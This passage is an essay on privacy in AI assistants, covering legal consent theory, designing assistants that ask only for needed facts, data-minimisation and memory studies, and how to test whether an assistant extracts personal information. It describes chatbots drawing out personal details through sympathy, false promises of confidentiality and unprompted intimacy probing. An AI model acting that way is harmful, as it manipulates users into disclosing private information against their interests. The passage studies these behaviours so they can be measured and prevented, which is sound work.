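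Deleting a chat may not erase it. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including those of people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but the court later required it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A provider therefore can't fully guarantee confidentiality, but it can reduce the risk by storing less, since a court can't obtain conversations that no longer exist.

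### Solove's murky consent

Solove argues that neither the American nor the European approach produces meaningful consent. Under the American approach, notice and choice, people's silence doesn't show what they want. The GDPR at least requires them to do something, but they still can't judge what a company's algorithms will do with their data, and they get so many requests that they stop considering each one. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the member states want websites to wait four months before asking again about cookies, which reflects the same concern about too many requests.

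Better notices would not solve this, in Solove's view, because short ones leave out what matters and accurate ones are too long. Abolishing consent would mean letting the government decide every use of data in advance. Instead, he proposes treating most privacy consent as *murky*, somewhere between full consent and none. It would give a company only a weak and limited licence to use data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid at any time. The company would also have four duties, which could apply to the woman's diabetes as follows:

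- **Obtain consent appropriately.** Solove wants stricter methods when the risk is higher, such as asking people to opt in through a pop-up alert. A provider that wanted to use her diagnosis for advertising would have to ask her clearly, and could not use the assistant's sympathy to get a yes.
- **Avoid thwarting reasonable expectations.** She would expect the assistant to leave sugary desserts out of the meal plan, and perhaps to remember why next week. She would not expect an advertiser to benefit from the diagnosis.
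- **Be loyal.** The provider could not use what she said against her interests, for instance by recommending a sponsored meal plan that suited her diabetes less well. This resembles a doctor's fiduciary duty.
- **Avoid unreasonable risk.** Keeping her diagnosis for years without a good reason, or passing it to a contractor with poor security, would breach this duty even if she had ticked a box.

These duties suit assistants better than most consent rules do, because they still apply after the user has consented. A duty of loyalty could stop an assistant from asking about income merely to improve an advertising profile, even if the terms of service allowed it. But "loyal" and "unreasonable" are vague. Almost every provider that sells advertisements serves someone besides the user, and regulators would have to decide how much of this to allow, often only after people had disclosed the information.

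### Elvy's response

Elvy agrees that consent in privacy law is failing but thinks Solove gives up too early on making it meaningful. She points to contract law, where some American courts have begun to examine online agreements from the consumer's side, checking whether a company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the person clearly agreed to them. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything on the page, let alone of terms behind a link. Regulators can apply the same tests to a privacy policy even if it isn't a contract.

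For an assistant, these tests would show that the permission a provider gets at registration is weak. A link to the terms below a "Continue" button gives users poor notice that the company may later use a diagnosis. The tests would help less when a request is clear and prominent but the user still can't evaluate it. A person can read "We may use your chats to improve our models" carefully and have little idea what follows from it. Solove's other three duties cover this problem, and Elvy's response isn't meant to replace them.

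Elvy also argues that a company relying on consent should obtain it properly whatever the risk, and that Solove, who would require stronger consent only when the risk is high, leaves the line between high and low risk unclear. Assistants make that line even harder to draw, since a conversation about dinner can become one about diabetes in a single message. But asking with equal care every time would add to the fatigue that makes people click without thinking. A sensible compromise would be to apply her standard to every request for consent, but have assistants use most disclosures only to answer the user so that they seldom need to ask.

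### Whether the duties restrict choice

A libertarian might object that, under murky consent, the law treats adults as unable to make a bargain. Some participants in Tran and colleagues' survey were willing to trade their chat history for a premium subscription. If regulators can later cancel such a deal, companies have less reason to offer it, and people who understand the trade and want it lose out. The duty of loyalty could even prohibit a deal that a user would choose again after learning every detail.

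This is a real drawback, though Solove keeps consent in the law partly to preserve such choices. The duties he proposes restrict what companies may do once a person consents, but people can still confide in an assistant or share their data. People can no longer give a company unlimited permission, but few users have knowingly asked for that option.

The objection is strongest when an offer is separate, states the price, the data and the use, and lets people refuse without losing the ordinary service. Solove calls *most* privacy consent fictitious, not all of it, so such an agreement could count as real consent. Regulators could then give it more weight than a box ticked at registration, while still prohibiting uses that put the person at unreasonable risk.

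## Designing assistants that ask only for what they need

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant's designers have to decide whether it asks her anything first, how it asks, which details reach the model, what the provider keeps and what the assistant reuses later. They could collect less about her at each point, often without making the advice worse. The main difficulty is that language models are poor at predicting which details an answer depends on.

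### Whether to ask

For each question an assistant might ask, a designer can check whether the user's reply would change the assistant's answer and, if so, whether a less specific reply would be enough.

| Fact | Would the advice change? | Vaguest version that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes. Children need smaller doses, and older people have a higher risk of stomach bleeding | An age band, such as 65 or over |
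| Other medicines | Yes. Some are dangerous in combination with ibuprofen | Whether she takes any on a short list, such as blood thinners |
| Pregnancy | Yes | Whether she is pregnant and, if so, roughly how far along |
| Name | No | None |
| Employer | No | None |

The assistant needs only her age band, because the advice is the same at 34 and at 51. A date of birth would give it the band too, but would also help someone identify her. More generally, a designer can group the possible replies to a question by the advice they lead to. If they all lead to the same advice, the assistant has no reason to ask. Otherwise it should ask only which group the user belongs to.

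Whether a question passes the test depends on the request. If the woman asked why her knee hurt, her work might matter, because kneeling all day can cause knee pain. The assistant could ask whether she kneels a lot, but it still wouldn't need to know who employs her. Under the same test, it could ask the man who could not sleep about his evening drinking, but not about why his marriage ended.

Almost any fact could change an answer slightly, so designers also have to consider how likely a change is and how much it would matter. Most people who ask about ibuprofen don't take blood thinners, but the assistant should check because the combination can cause serious bleeding. It shouldn't ask about income if the answer would only change which brand it suggests. Developers who train models to ask questions could use the same test to decide which questions to reward.

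Sometimes the assistant can avoid a question by putting the conditions in its answer, as the leaflet in the packet does. It could tell the woman to check with a pharmacist if she takes blood thinners, and she wouldn't have to disclose whether she does. But she would have to apply the advice herself, and in the British trial of medical assistants, participants often failed to use a correct suggestion from the model. A short list of warnings is probably fine for ibuprofen, but if a dose depended on age, weight and kidney function together, it would be safer to ask.

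### How to ask

A considerate assistant explains why it is asking a question and makes it easy to decline. For example, it might write, "Do you take blood thinners or blood pressure tablets? Some are risky with ibuprofen. If you'd rather not say, I can list the ones to check." The user can then judge whether the question is relevant. The explanation also has to be complete. If the provider also uses the answer for advertising, an explanation that mentions only safety would mislead the user.

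Assistants usually ask in the middle of a task, which can make it harder to refuse. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) cites research on smartphone permissions suggesting that people agree more often when an app asks mid-task, especially if it gives a poor reason or none.

If the woman declines, the assistant should give the best general answer it can, with warnings, and not ask again. The disclosure experiments did not test repeated requests, so the main reason not to ask again is respect for her decision. She can always return to the subject herself. The assistant should keep any record of the refusal only until the conversation ends, because a stored note that she wouldn't say whether she was pregnant could be almost as revealing as an answer.

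### What to send

Users also share details that nobody asked for. The woman might paste in a whole letter from her clinic, including her name, address and employer. Software on her device could remove these before sending the message, if it could tell which details the answer needed.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much personal information could be removed from users' prompts. *Data minimisation* is the principle of collecting only the personal information that a stated purpose needs. The researchers took 533 messages containing personal details from real chatbot conversations and multiple-choice exam questions in medicine and law. GPT-4o marked the details, and the researchers could then *redact* each one (replace it with a label such as "[NAME]"), *abstract* it ("New York" becomes "a city in the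 U.S.") or keep it.

They looked for the version of each message that revealed the least while the answer stayed good enough:

$$\max_{a}\ \text{privacy}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{quality}(a) \ge \gamma$$

Here *a* is one set of choices about all the details in a message, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. A message with five details has 3⁵ = 243 possible versions, so the researchers designed a search that tries the most private ones first:

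1. **Test each detail alone.** The search redacts it and then abstracts it, leaving the rest of the message intact. If both changes spoil the answer, the search keeps that detail from then on.
2. **Start with as little as possible.** The search redacts every other detail, or abstracts it if redaction failed in the first step.
3. **Check the answer.** If it is good enough, the search stops.
4. **Reveal slightly more.** If not, the search creates new versions that each make one detail a step more revealing, and checks the most private untested version next.

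A small language model judged which of two versions was more private. Its choices matched human judgments 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where people largely agreed with one another. For the conversations, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was as good as the one given to the full message. For the exam questions, the model answering them had to choose the correct answer all five times.

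| Model that answered | Details redacted, conversations | Abstracted, conversations | Kept, conversations | Details redacted, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
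| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep (32B) | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models can work with less personal information. The trend is uneven, since Exaone needed more details than the much smaller 7B version of Qwen, and the largest gap is between the tiny 0.5B model and all the others.

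The high percentages overstate how much personal detail an assistant can do without. Software put the redacted details back into each answer before GPT-4o judged it, so a name that the model only had to copy into a letter counted as removable. The percentages also combine every kind of detail, so a street name counts as much as a medicine. All nine models could already reliably answer the exam questions used, and may have seen some of them in training.

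The search in effect applies the necessity test by removing a fact and checking whether the answer gets worse. But it can't protect the person who wrote the message, because it needs the answer to the full message for comparison, and by then the provider has received everything. A live system therefore has to predict what it can leave out before sending the message.

When the researchers asked the models to choose directly what to reveal, the models usually revealed more than the search had found GPT-5 needed. They tended to abstract details they could have redacted, even though their instructions explained that redaction protected more. On the medical questions, nearly all their choices revealed too much. On other messages, some choices removed more than the search had and still led to a good answer, so the search doesn't always find the true minimum.

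Telling an assistant to "ask only for what you need" is therefore unlikely to be enough. A provider could run the search in advance on invented messages about common tasks and use the results to list the facts each task requires. A pharmacist could then check the facts listed for questions about ibuprofen.

Redaction also made it hard to guess what was missing. Using the rest of the message, two other models recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of redacted details and between 5.6% and 14.9% of abstracted ones, depending on the source of the messages. But this test counted only the original wording, and a reader can learn something sensitive without it. The traveller who wanted cooked food, no alcohol and an aisle seat never wrote that she was pregnant, so there would have been no mention of it to redact.

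### Showing users what they are about to send

Users could also make these decisions themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The students did not know the study was about privacy. In their second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth or social security numbers. It let them remove each item, replace it with a fake one or, in some cases, make it vaguer. It also linked to settings for model training and memory.

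Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, one withheld a few details at first and then stopped, and one barely used the chatbot. With the panel, nine tried to send a message containing many personal details. Three of them anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged. Four students also began deleting details by hand before sending.

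Most of the students decided what to share by asking whether the task needed it, which is close to the necessity test. One reread the question about a car lease, decided that dates of birth didn't matter and removed them. Another replaced street addresses with the state and postcode, which seemed enough to estimate travel times. People may therefore be able to apply the test quite well when reminded to.

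The students relied heavily on the reminder, though. The researchers had designed the panel to ignore health and financial details, and only one student looked for sensitive information it had missed. Four others noticed or suspected that it had missed some, but did nothing.

This study was small and its users were unusually technical. They always used the panel second, so some of the change may be due to practice. The documents were also invented, and removing a stranger's social security number from a contract is much easier than deciding whether to mention your own drinking. A panel that highlighted "a bottle of wine every night" might help the man who wrote it reconsider sharing it, or it might make him feel he had said something shameful.

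### What to keep

Once the assistant has answered, a provider can handle the memory of what the user said in several ways.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic memory | The assistant chooses what to save | Users may not know what it has saved |
| Confirmed memory | The assistant asks before saving | Frequent requests interrupt people, who may stop reading them |
| Expiry | The provider deletes each note after a set time | Someone has to decide how long each fact will matter |
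| Temporary chat | The assistant carries nothing into later chats | The user has to choose it in advance, and the provider may still store the transcript |

Automatic memory is the most convenient and gives users the least control. In the audits of ChatGPT's saved notes, users had explicitly requested only about one in twenty. Having users confirm every note would be tedious, but an assistant could ask only about sensitive ones. The 65 people with notes in the February 2026 audit had about 32 each, of which roughly two contained special-category data. Asking about those alone would have meant about two interruptions per person. The assistant would miss some sensitive notes, since the model that labelled the notes often made mistakes.

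Expiry dates suit facts that soon stop being useful. The assistant could delete a note about a sore knee after a month, but forgetting a penicillin allergy could be dangerous. It could ask the user how long to keep a fact like that.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* also provides some evidence about temporary chats. Each of the 127 participants talked to either a "stranger" or a "companion" chatbot, answering scripted questions about loneliness on one day and hobbies on the other. The stranger promised to forget each conversation, while the companion promised to remember and displayed the first conversation on the second day.

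People were clearly more comfortable with the stranger only when loneliness was the first topic (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2). They also wrote longer answers about loneliness to the stranger, averaging 86 words compared with 73, but this difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). They rated their own honesty about the same with both. The promise seems to have made people more comfortable at first, but it is unclear whether it made them say more.

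The experiment can't isolate the effect of temporary memory, because the stranger chatbot also told people that forgetting would keep it from judging them. That reassurance alone might explain the result. The researchers also logged every message from both groups to debug the system and count words, although they did not read the content. So the chatbot could forget a conversation, as promised, while the researchers still had a copy. A temporary chat has the same problem if its label describes only what the assistant will remember.

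When hobbies came first, people had a stronger desire to continue with the companion than with the stranger (5.48 compared with 4.43 after the first day). This gives a provider that wants people to return a commercial reason to prefer memory. Several people who talked to the companion said starting with hobbies made it easier to open up about relationships later. A designer could use this order to draw out more personal information, but questions about favourite books would fail the necessity test when someone wants advice on ibuprofen.

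### What to reuse

An assistant that stores a long history doesn't have to give all of it to the model each time. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested a filter that ranks the sentences in a history by their similarity to the user's current request and passes on only the closest matches. They used 180 questions about invented users, and for each one a model had to choose which of four replies suited the user best.

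When a filter cut the personal history to about 5%, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly 54.4% of the time, the same as with the full history. GPT-5.6-terra scored 40.6%, compared with 43.3% for the full history. When the models received only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, their scores rose to 70.0% and 58.9%, respectively. In this test, irrelevant personal history made the choices worse, so using less of it would help both privacy and accuracy. However, the filter often failed to find the right passage, and the test used multiple-choice questions about fictional people.

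Worryingly, the filtered history did worse than the full history when the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference. On the 30 questions of this kind, it led to five more wrong choices than the full history, and a summary of the same length led to ten more. A shortened history can include the preference and omit the later request to forget it. Hayashi and Shin therefore argue that the assistant has to delete the information from the stored history. The filter also reduces only what the model receives, and the provider still holds everything.

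A fact's relevance to a request doesn't always justify reusing it. The woman's pregnancy might be relevant to an email about her working hours, but she may not have told her employer. An assistant could record why she shared a fact and ask her before including that fact in a message to anyone else.

### Asking for permission in conversation

Some uses need the user's separate permission, and assistants have asked for it in conversation. In 2021, Amazon let third-party apps for its voice assistant Alexa ask for personal data aloud. In Amazon's example, a user orders a taxi, and Alexa asks to share their name, location and phone number with the taxi app. The user says "I approve" or "no".

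Seymour and colleagues identified several problems with Alexa's spoken permission requests. Alexa prompted people again after eight seconds, which pressured them to answer quickly. The request took about 20 seconds to hear but omitted the app developer's name, and users could not withdraw permission by voice. Refusing would probably have ended the task. Alexa also used the same voice for its own requests and for third-party apps, so an app could imitate an official permission request.

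In a follow-up study, *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) asked eight experts from universities, industry and public policy to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. Seven received high ratings for relevance, practicality and ease of use. They included requiring a clear statement of agreement, telling people how to withdraw it, letting them do so by voice and making the request sound different from a third-party app. One expert added that an app should ask only for the permissions its purpose requires.

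The experts also warned companies against asking for consent they don't need. If a company would use the data anyway, on another legal ground, asking suggests that the user has a choice when they don't. If an assistant asks "Is it all right if I use this to improve?" and the user says no, the company should stop using the message for training.

Text removes the eight-second limit and leaves room for detail, but users still cannot tell the voices apart. A business can write a system prompt that makes its custom chatbot ask for permission in the same friendly tone it uses for everything else. A provider could avoid this by showing such requests in a fixed box outside the conversation, with wording that neither the model nor the business can change. The box could show who would receive the information and what they would use it for, and include a link for withdrawing permission later.

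### The developers' written rules

Two large developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its assistant Claude, lists several user protections that a business deploying Claude can't switch off. Claude should not help with clearly illegal actions against users, including "unauthorized data collection or privacy violations", and should not "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", for instance by exploiting their emotions.

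These rules would probably forbid a system prompt that used false promises of confidentiality to obtain secrets. They are less clear about a shop that has its chatbot ask customers for their income. Asking may be legal in much of the United States if the shop's privacy policy covers it, and a plain question is hardly manipulation. The question would still fail the necessity test if income made no difference to the answer. Askell and colleagues discourage needless clarifying questions in simple tasks, but their reason is that such questions make Claude annoying and less useful.

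OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits in general terms to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". OpenAI also promises in it not to let people use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. An August 2026 update clarified the principles for how models should relate to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list no changes on privacy.

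Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always follow these documents. OpenAI describes the Model Spec partly as a target for future behavior. The documents also govern only the models, so they can't stop a provider from keeping a transcript or using it for advertising. Preventing that would require duties on the company, such as those Solove proposes.

### The costs of asking less

The most serious drawback of asking less is a worse answer. If a designer forgets to list a medicine, someone could get dangerous advice, and a model that has learned to avoid sensitive questions might not ask about pregnancy at all. For medical questions, it makes sense to ask about any fact that might matter, but to set strict limits on how much detail the assistant requests and how long the provider keeps it. For restaurant recommendations, the assistant can guess, because the user can correct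 a bad suggestion.

Privacy controls also interrupt people. Some students in the panel study anonymised details because it took only a click. Others avoided fake names because they would have had to correct them in the reply. If an assistant asked for confirmation at every step, many people would presumably approve everything, as they do with cookie notices. Defaults that collect little are better in this respect because they protect people who never open a settings page.

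Too much caution could also hurt people who benefit from confiding. Someone who writes about a bereavement may take a privacy warning as a sign that the assistant would rather not hear about it. Designers can avoid much of this harm by applying the necessity test to the assistant's questions and limiting what the provider keeps, without discouraging users from sharing what they like.

Finally, privacy protections can make people disclose more. One student in the panel study turned off model training and memory, then stopped anonymising messages. The promise to forget made people more comfortable talking about loneliness. Even a supportive remark can change how people see a chatbot. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) showed people a short display of a chatbot's supposed thinking before its advice. People found the chatbot warmer and more caring when the display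 described emotional support, although the chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions in every version. The experiment did not measure disclosure, but people in the trial of reciprocal chatbots lied less to those that combined sympathy with promises of confidentiality, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

More disclosure isn't necessarily a problem if the protection is real and the user understands it. The student who stopped anonymising was still sending names and addresses to the company, which could store them even without using them for training. A more honest label on such a setting would also include its limits: "We won't train our models on this chat. We will still store it, and our staff may read it."

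## Testing whether an assistant extracts personal information

Counting the personal facts a user disclosed isn't enough to tell whether the assistant extracted them. An assistant that obtained ten facts may have pried, or the user may have pasted in a CV. Extraction depends on whether the task needed each fact and whether the user would otherwise have withheld it. Researchers can decide in advance what a task needs by checking which facts would change the answer. But they can only estimate what a user would have withheld, by comparing the conversation with a situation in which the assistant had no chance to draw the fact out.

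### Baselines for what users would withhold

**A plain form.** An optional form shows every request and lets people skip any of them, so friendliness can't affect their answers. In Zhan and colleagues' study, far fewer people gave information on the form than in conversation with a chatbot. But people also skip forms because typing is tedious, so a blank field doesn't prove that someone wanted to keep the information private. A form also covers only the facts its designer thought of, and few forms include a field for family disagreements such as a mother's opposition to a wedding. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) points out that chats may reveal far more about a person's circumstances than form fields do.

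Researchers can compare the assistant under test with a neutral chatbot, which answers requests without any instruction to seek personal information. The comparison shows how much more people share because of the assistant's extra questions or warmth. It doesn't show what they would have refused to share, since someone who never mentions her job to the neutral chatbot may have had no reason to. Researchers also have to check that the chatbot is neutral. If it habitually ends its replies with personal questions, it will draw out information too, and the comparison will understate how much the assistant extracts.

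Researchers could ask participants in advance which facts they would want to keep from the provider. This test fits the definition of extraction most closely, but people don't always act on their stated views. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used answers from 1,000 people in five published studies to test how well nine language models could predict each person's decisions about sharing data. The models received some or all of three kinds of information: demographics, experience with AI and stated privacy attitudes. Attitudes alone were often not the best predictor.

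That result is a weaker objection to this baseline than it seems. The study measured general attitudes, such as whether it usually bothers people when online companies ask for personal information. A question about sharing one fact with one recipient might predict behavior much better. The study also measured behavior with questionnaires, including one that asked how often people shared their name or phone number with a chatbot, so it shows a gap between two kinds of answer, not between answers and observed behavior. A bigger problem for the baseline is that people who have just marked their income as private will probably be on their guard when the chatbot asks about it. Researchers could reduce this effect by asking the privacy questions a week earlier, among many unrelated ones.

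Participants could instead reread their conversation afterward and mark anything they wish they hadn't shared. This can't influence the conversation, but hindsight can distort the answers. Participants may forgive an intrusive question if they got good advice, or regret facts they volunteered if they have just learned that staff can read chats.

Researchers would do best to compare the assistant with a neutral chatbot and ask people beforehand which specific facts they want to keep private. If people tell the assistant more than they tell the neutral chatbot, and they had marked the extra facts as private, that is strong evidence of extraction. If they hadn't, they may just have enjoyed talking to the assistant more.

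### A test with simulated users

In VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated user, played by a language model, hidden facts to reveal only in response to matching questions. A test for extraction could use the same method but also include facts that the assistant has no reason to seek:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Researchers write ordinary requests, such as the woman's question about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee.
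2. **Label the facts.** They give each simulated user a set of facts and label each one as needed or unneeded for the task. Huang and colleagues had three language models judge independently whether each task required each detail. An expert, such as a pharmacist, should check these labels before anyone sees the results.
3. **Set rules for revealing them.** Each fact has a rule for when the simulated user gives it up.
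4. **Run many conversations.** Each should last several turns. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that most of the human-like behaviors they tested for tended to appear only after the first reply. An assistant's personal questions may also come late.
5. **Check the simulated user.** A language model may blurt out a fact against its rules. Kwok and colleagues had software check each message from their simulated users and request a new one if it failed, up to 12 times.
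6. **Score the assistant.** Researchers count what it asked for, obtained and promised.

The woman's ten facts might have these rules:

| Fact | Needed? | When the simulated user reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Age band, other medicines, pregnancy | Yes | When the assistant asks |
| Name, employer | No | When the assistant asks |
| Income | No | Only if the assistant asks again after a refusal |
| Recent divorce | No | After a sympathetic remark about stress |
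| Address, religion, sexual orientation | No | Never |

The rules should vary between simulated users because people vary. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), which tests whether assistants ask about preferences they could use later, acknowledges that its simulated user doesn't reflect differences in how people answer questions, volunteer preferences or revise them.

Four measures cover the main ways an assistant could go wrong:

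- **Unneeded questions:** how many unneeded facts the assistant asks about per conversation.
- **Unneeded facts obtained:** the share of unneeded facts that the simulated user reveals, with volunteered facts counted separately.
- **Repeated questions:** how often the assistant asks for a fact again after the user has declined to give it.
- **False assurances:** how often the assistant makes a promise about privacy that contradicts what the provider does, such as "this stays between us".

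Researchers should also report how many *needed* facts the assistant obtains. Otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score even if it never asked for a needed fact, such as whether the user takes blood thinners.

Some of the four measures depend more on the rules than others. Unneeded questions and false assurances mostly reflect the assistant's conduct, while the number of facts obtained also depends on what the designers decided the simulated user would reveal. If the rules make every simulated user confide after a kind remark, a warm assistant will score badly, but that wouldn't show that warmth makes real people confide.

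### A worked example

Suppose the assistant obtains an average of 1.4 of the seven unneeded facts, or 20%. On an optional form that lists the same facts, the average is 0.35, or 5%. The excess is

$$\frac{1.4 - 0.35}{7} = 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points. That is about one extra unneeded fact per conversation.

The result depends on the baseline. If a neutral chatbot obtained 0.7 of the seven facts because people mention things in passing, the excess over that chatbot would be only 10 points. If the users are simulated, the designers also have to write rules for how those users fill in the form. They should base the rules on how real people fill in such forms, or they will in effect be choosing the baseline themselves.

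The uncertainty depends on how many conversations the researchers run and on whether users tend to reveal the facts together. One conversation provides seven separate pieces of evidence if users reveal each fact independently of the others, but only one if they reveal either everything or nothing. The table gives the 95% margin of error around the 15-point excess in both cases, with equal numbers of conversations and forms.

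| Conversations (and forms) | Facts independent | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±6.7 points | ±17.9 points |
| 100 | ±3.4 points | ±8.9 points |
| 400 | ±1.7 points | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±0.8 points | ±2.2 points |

Quadrupling the number of conversations halves the margin. Real results would probably fall between the two columns, because someone who discusses her divorce is more likely to mention her income too. With 25 conversations, the researchers might not distinguish the excess from zero. In either case, 400 conversations would be enough to do so.

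These margins assume that every conversation involves a different user and a comparable task. Running one simulated user 400 times would show precisely how the assistant treats that user, but very little about how it treats anyone else. Researchers should therefore add more tasks and more varied users before repeating any.

### Checking the detector

Researchers use software to find the disclosures because thousands of conversations are too many to read by hand. Zhan and colleagues used a language model called NuExtract, whose output agreed with one human coder's at a kappa of 0.818 across 1,612 turns. The kappa for Microsoft Presidio, an older tool for finding personal information, was only 0.32.

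*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a program each mark 10% of messages as containing personal information. By chance, they would both mark 1% of messages and both leave 81% unmarked, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. At these rates, a kappa of 0.818 would mean agreement on about 97% of messages, and a kappa of 0.32 would mean agreement on about 88%.

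Accuracy alone can make a poor detector look good. In Karnam and colleagues' study of ChatGPT histories, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time. But if 22% of the checked turns contained personal data, the same share as in the whole collection, a program that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time.

Even a good detector can distort a comparison. Suppose it finds 90% of the facts that users reveal and wrongly reports 3% of the facts they don't reveal. An assistant that actually obtains 20% of unneeded facts would appear to obtain 20.4%, and a neutral chatbot that obtains 5% would appear to obtain about 7.4%. The measured gap would be about 13 percentage points instead of the true 15.

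Errors that vary between chatbot strategies are worse, because they can create a false difference or hide a real one. People may reveal things more indirectly in a sympathetic conversation, and a detector may miss indirect remarks more often. This could partly explain why the reciprocal chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial seemed to obtain fewer facts than the blunter ones. The paper gives one overall kappa, so readers can't check whether NuExtract was equally accurate for every strategy. With only one human coder, they also can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

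Simulated users make disclosures easier to detect, because the researchers already know every fact and only have to check whether it appears. They still need to judge which facts a question seeks, whether the user refused and whether a promise was false. Language models can also make these judgments, but they may favor models from their own family. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used models from three companies as judges and found signs that Gemini was more lenient than the others towards Gemini models in one category. A test should use judges from several companies and compare samples of their labels with labels from at least two people.

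### What existing tests measure

Several published tests cover behavior that could encourage disclosure. In Ibrahim and colleagues' AnthroBench, a simulated user holds 960 five-turn conversations with each model. Three other language models label the replies for 13 human-like behaviors, and a pronoun count measures a fourteenth, the use of words such as "I". In a sample conversation, the model claims to have coped with social anxiety and then asks what has worked for the user. AnthroBench scores the invented experience but not the request for personal information.

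*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to 368 messages from users who seek companionship. Its "user retention" label includes follow-up questions that prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs, but it doesn't distinguish questions about a favorite film from questions about a painful memory. Each test is also a single message and reply, so it can't show whether a model would accept a user's refusal to answer.

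DarkBench uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulation, such as favoring the developer's products or pretending to be a friend, but none concerns personal information. OP-Bench (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 items to test whether an assistant overuses what it remembers, for instance by bringing up a user's hobbies in an unrelated answer. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. But OP-Bench starts with facts the assistant already has and doesn't examine how it got them.

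In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a language model questions an assistant to see whether it will reveal a user's secret, such as a surprise party. To test whether an assistant draws out secrets instead, researchers could reverse the roles and have the assistant talk to a simulated user with a secret. VagueBench and *Ask Now, Use Later* reward assistants for asking useful questions, but the papers behind both warn that the same training could lead them to ask intrusive ones.

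*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) studies customer-service chatbots that try to get particular information from customers. Its automatic judge records whether the customer answers or refuses, which an extraction test would also need to do. The judge also gives higher scores to questions that fit smoothly into the conversation. An extraction test should not reward this, because customers may be less likely to notice what such questions are for.

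*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) comes closest to measuring intrusive questions. Its human study evaluates whether a model's questions are helpful, unnecessary, annoying, invasive or unsafe. These ratings would catch a blunt demand for someone's income, but could miss a gentler approach like that of the reciprocal chatbots. People did not find those chatbots' questions significantly less relevant than the benign chatbots' questions.

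In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) name part of the problem "Unprompted Intimacy Probing", which means raising emotionally personal topics that the user did not bring up. They interviewed 34 adults under 30 about pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed obvious intrusions on privacy but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behavior. This is another reason not to rely on users' complaints to detect extraction.

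A measure of extraction needs to label which personal facts a task requires, record whether the assistant seeks any others, and compare the result with what users would have withheld. None of these tests does all three. AnthroBench, INTIMA, DarkBench and OP-Bench also don't measure whether an assistant repeats questions after a refusal or falsely promises confidentiality.

### Limits of simulations, trials and donated chats

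A simulated user feels no loneliness, embarrassment or gratitude, so it can't show whether an assistant's warmth would lead a person to confide. It can still sound human. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate sample conversations, the simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the assistants only 3.47. But simulated answers often didn't match real ones in PrivacySIM, where the best model gave the same answer as the person only 40.4% of the time. That is better than the 20% expected from random guessing on a five-point scale, but not accurate enough to replace participants. Larger models and more reasoning barely improved the match.

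Trials with real people can measure the effect of rapport, but they are hard to run ethically. If researchers announce that a chatbot will try to extract personal information, participants will be more guarded. If they don't, people reveal private facts without knowing the study's purpose. Zhan and colleagues explained the purpose of their trial only afterwards, and ran every chatbot on their university's own computers so that no outside company would receive the conversations.

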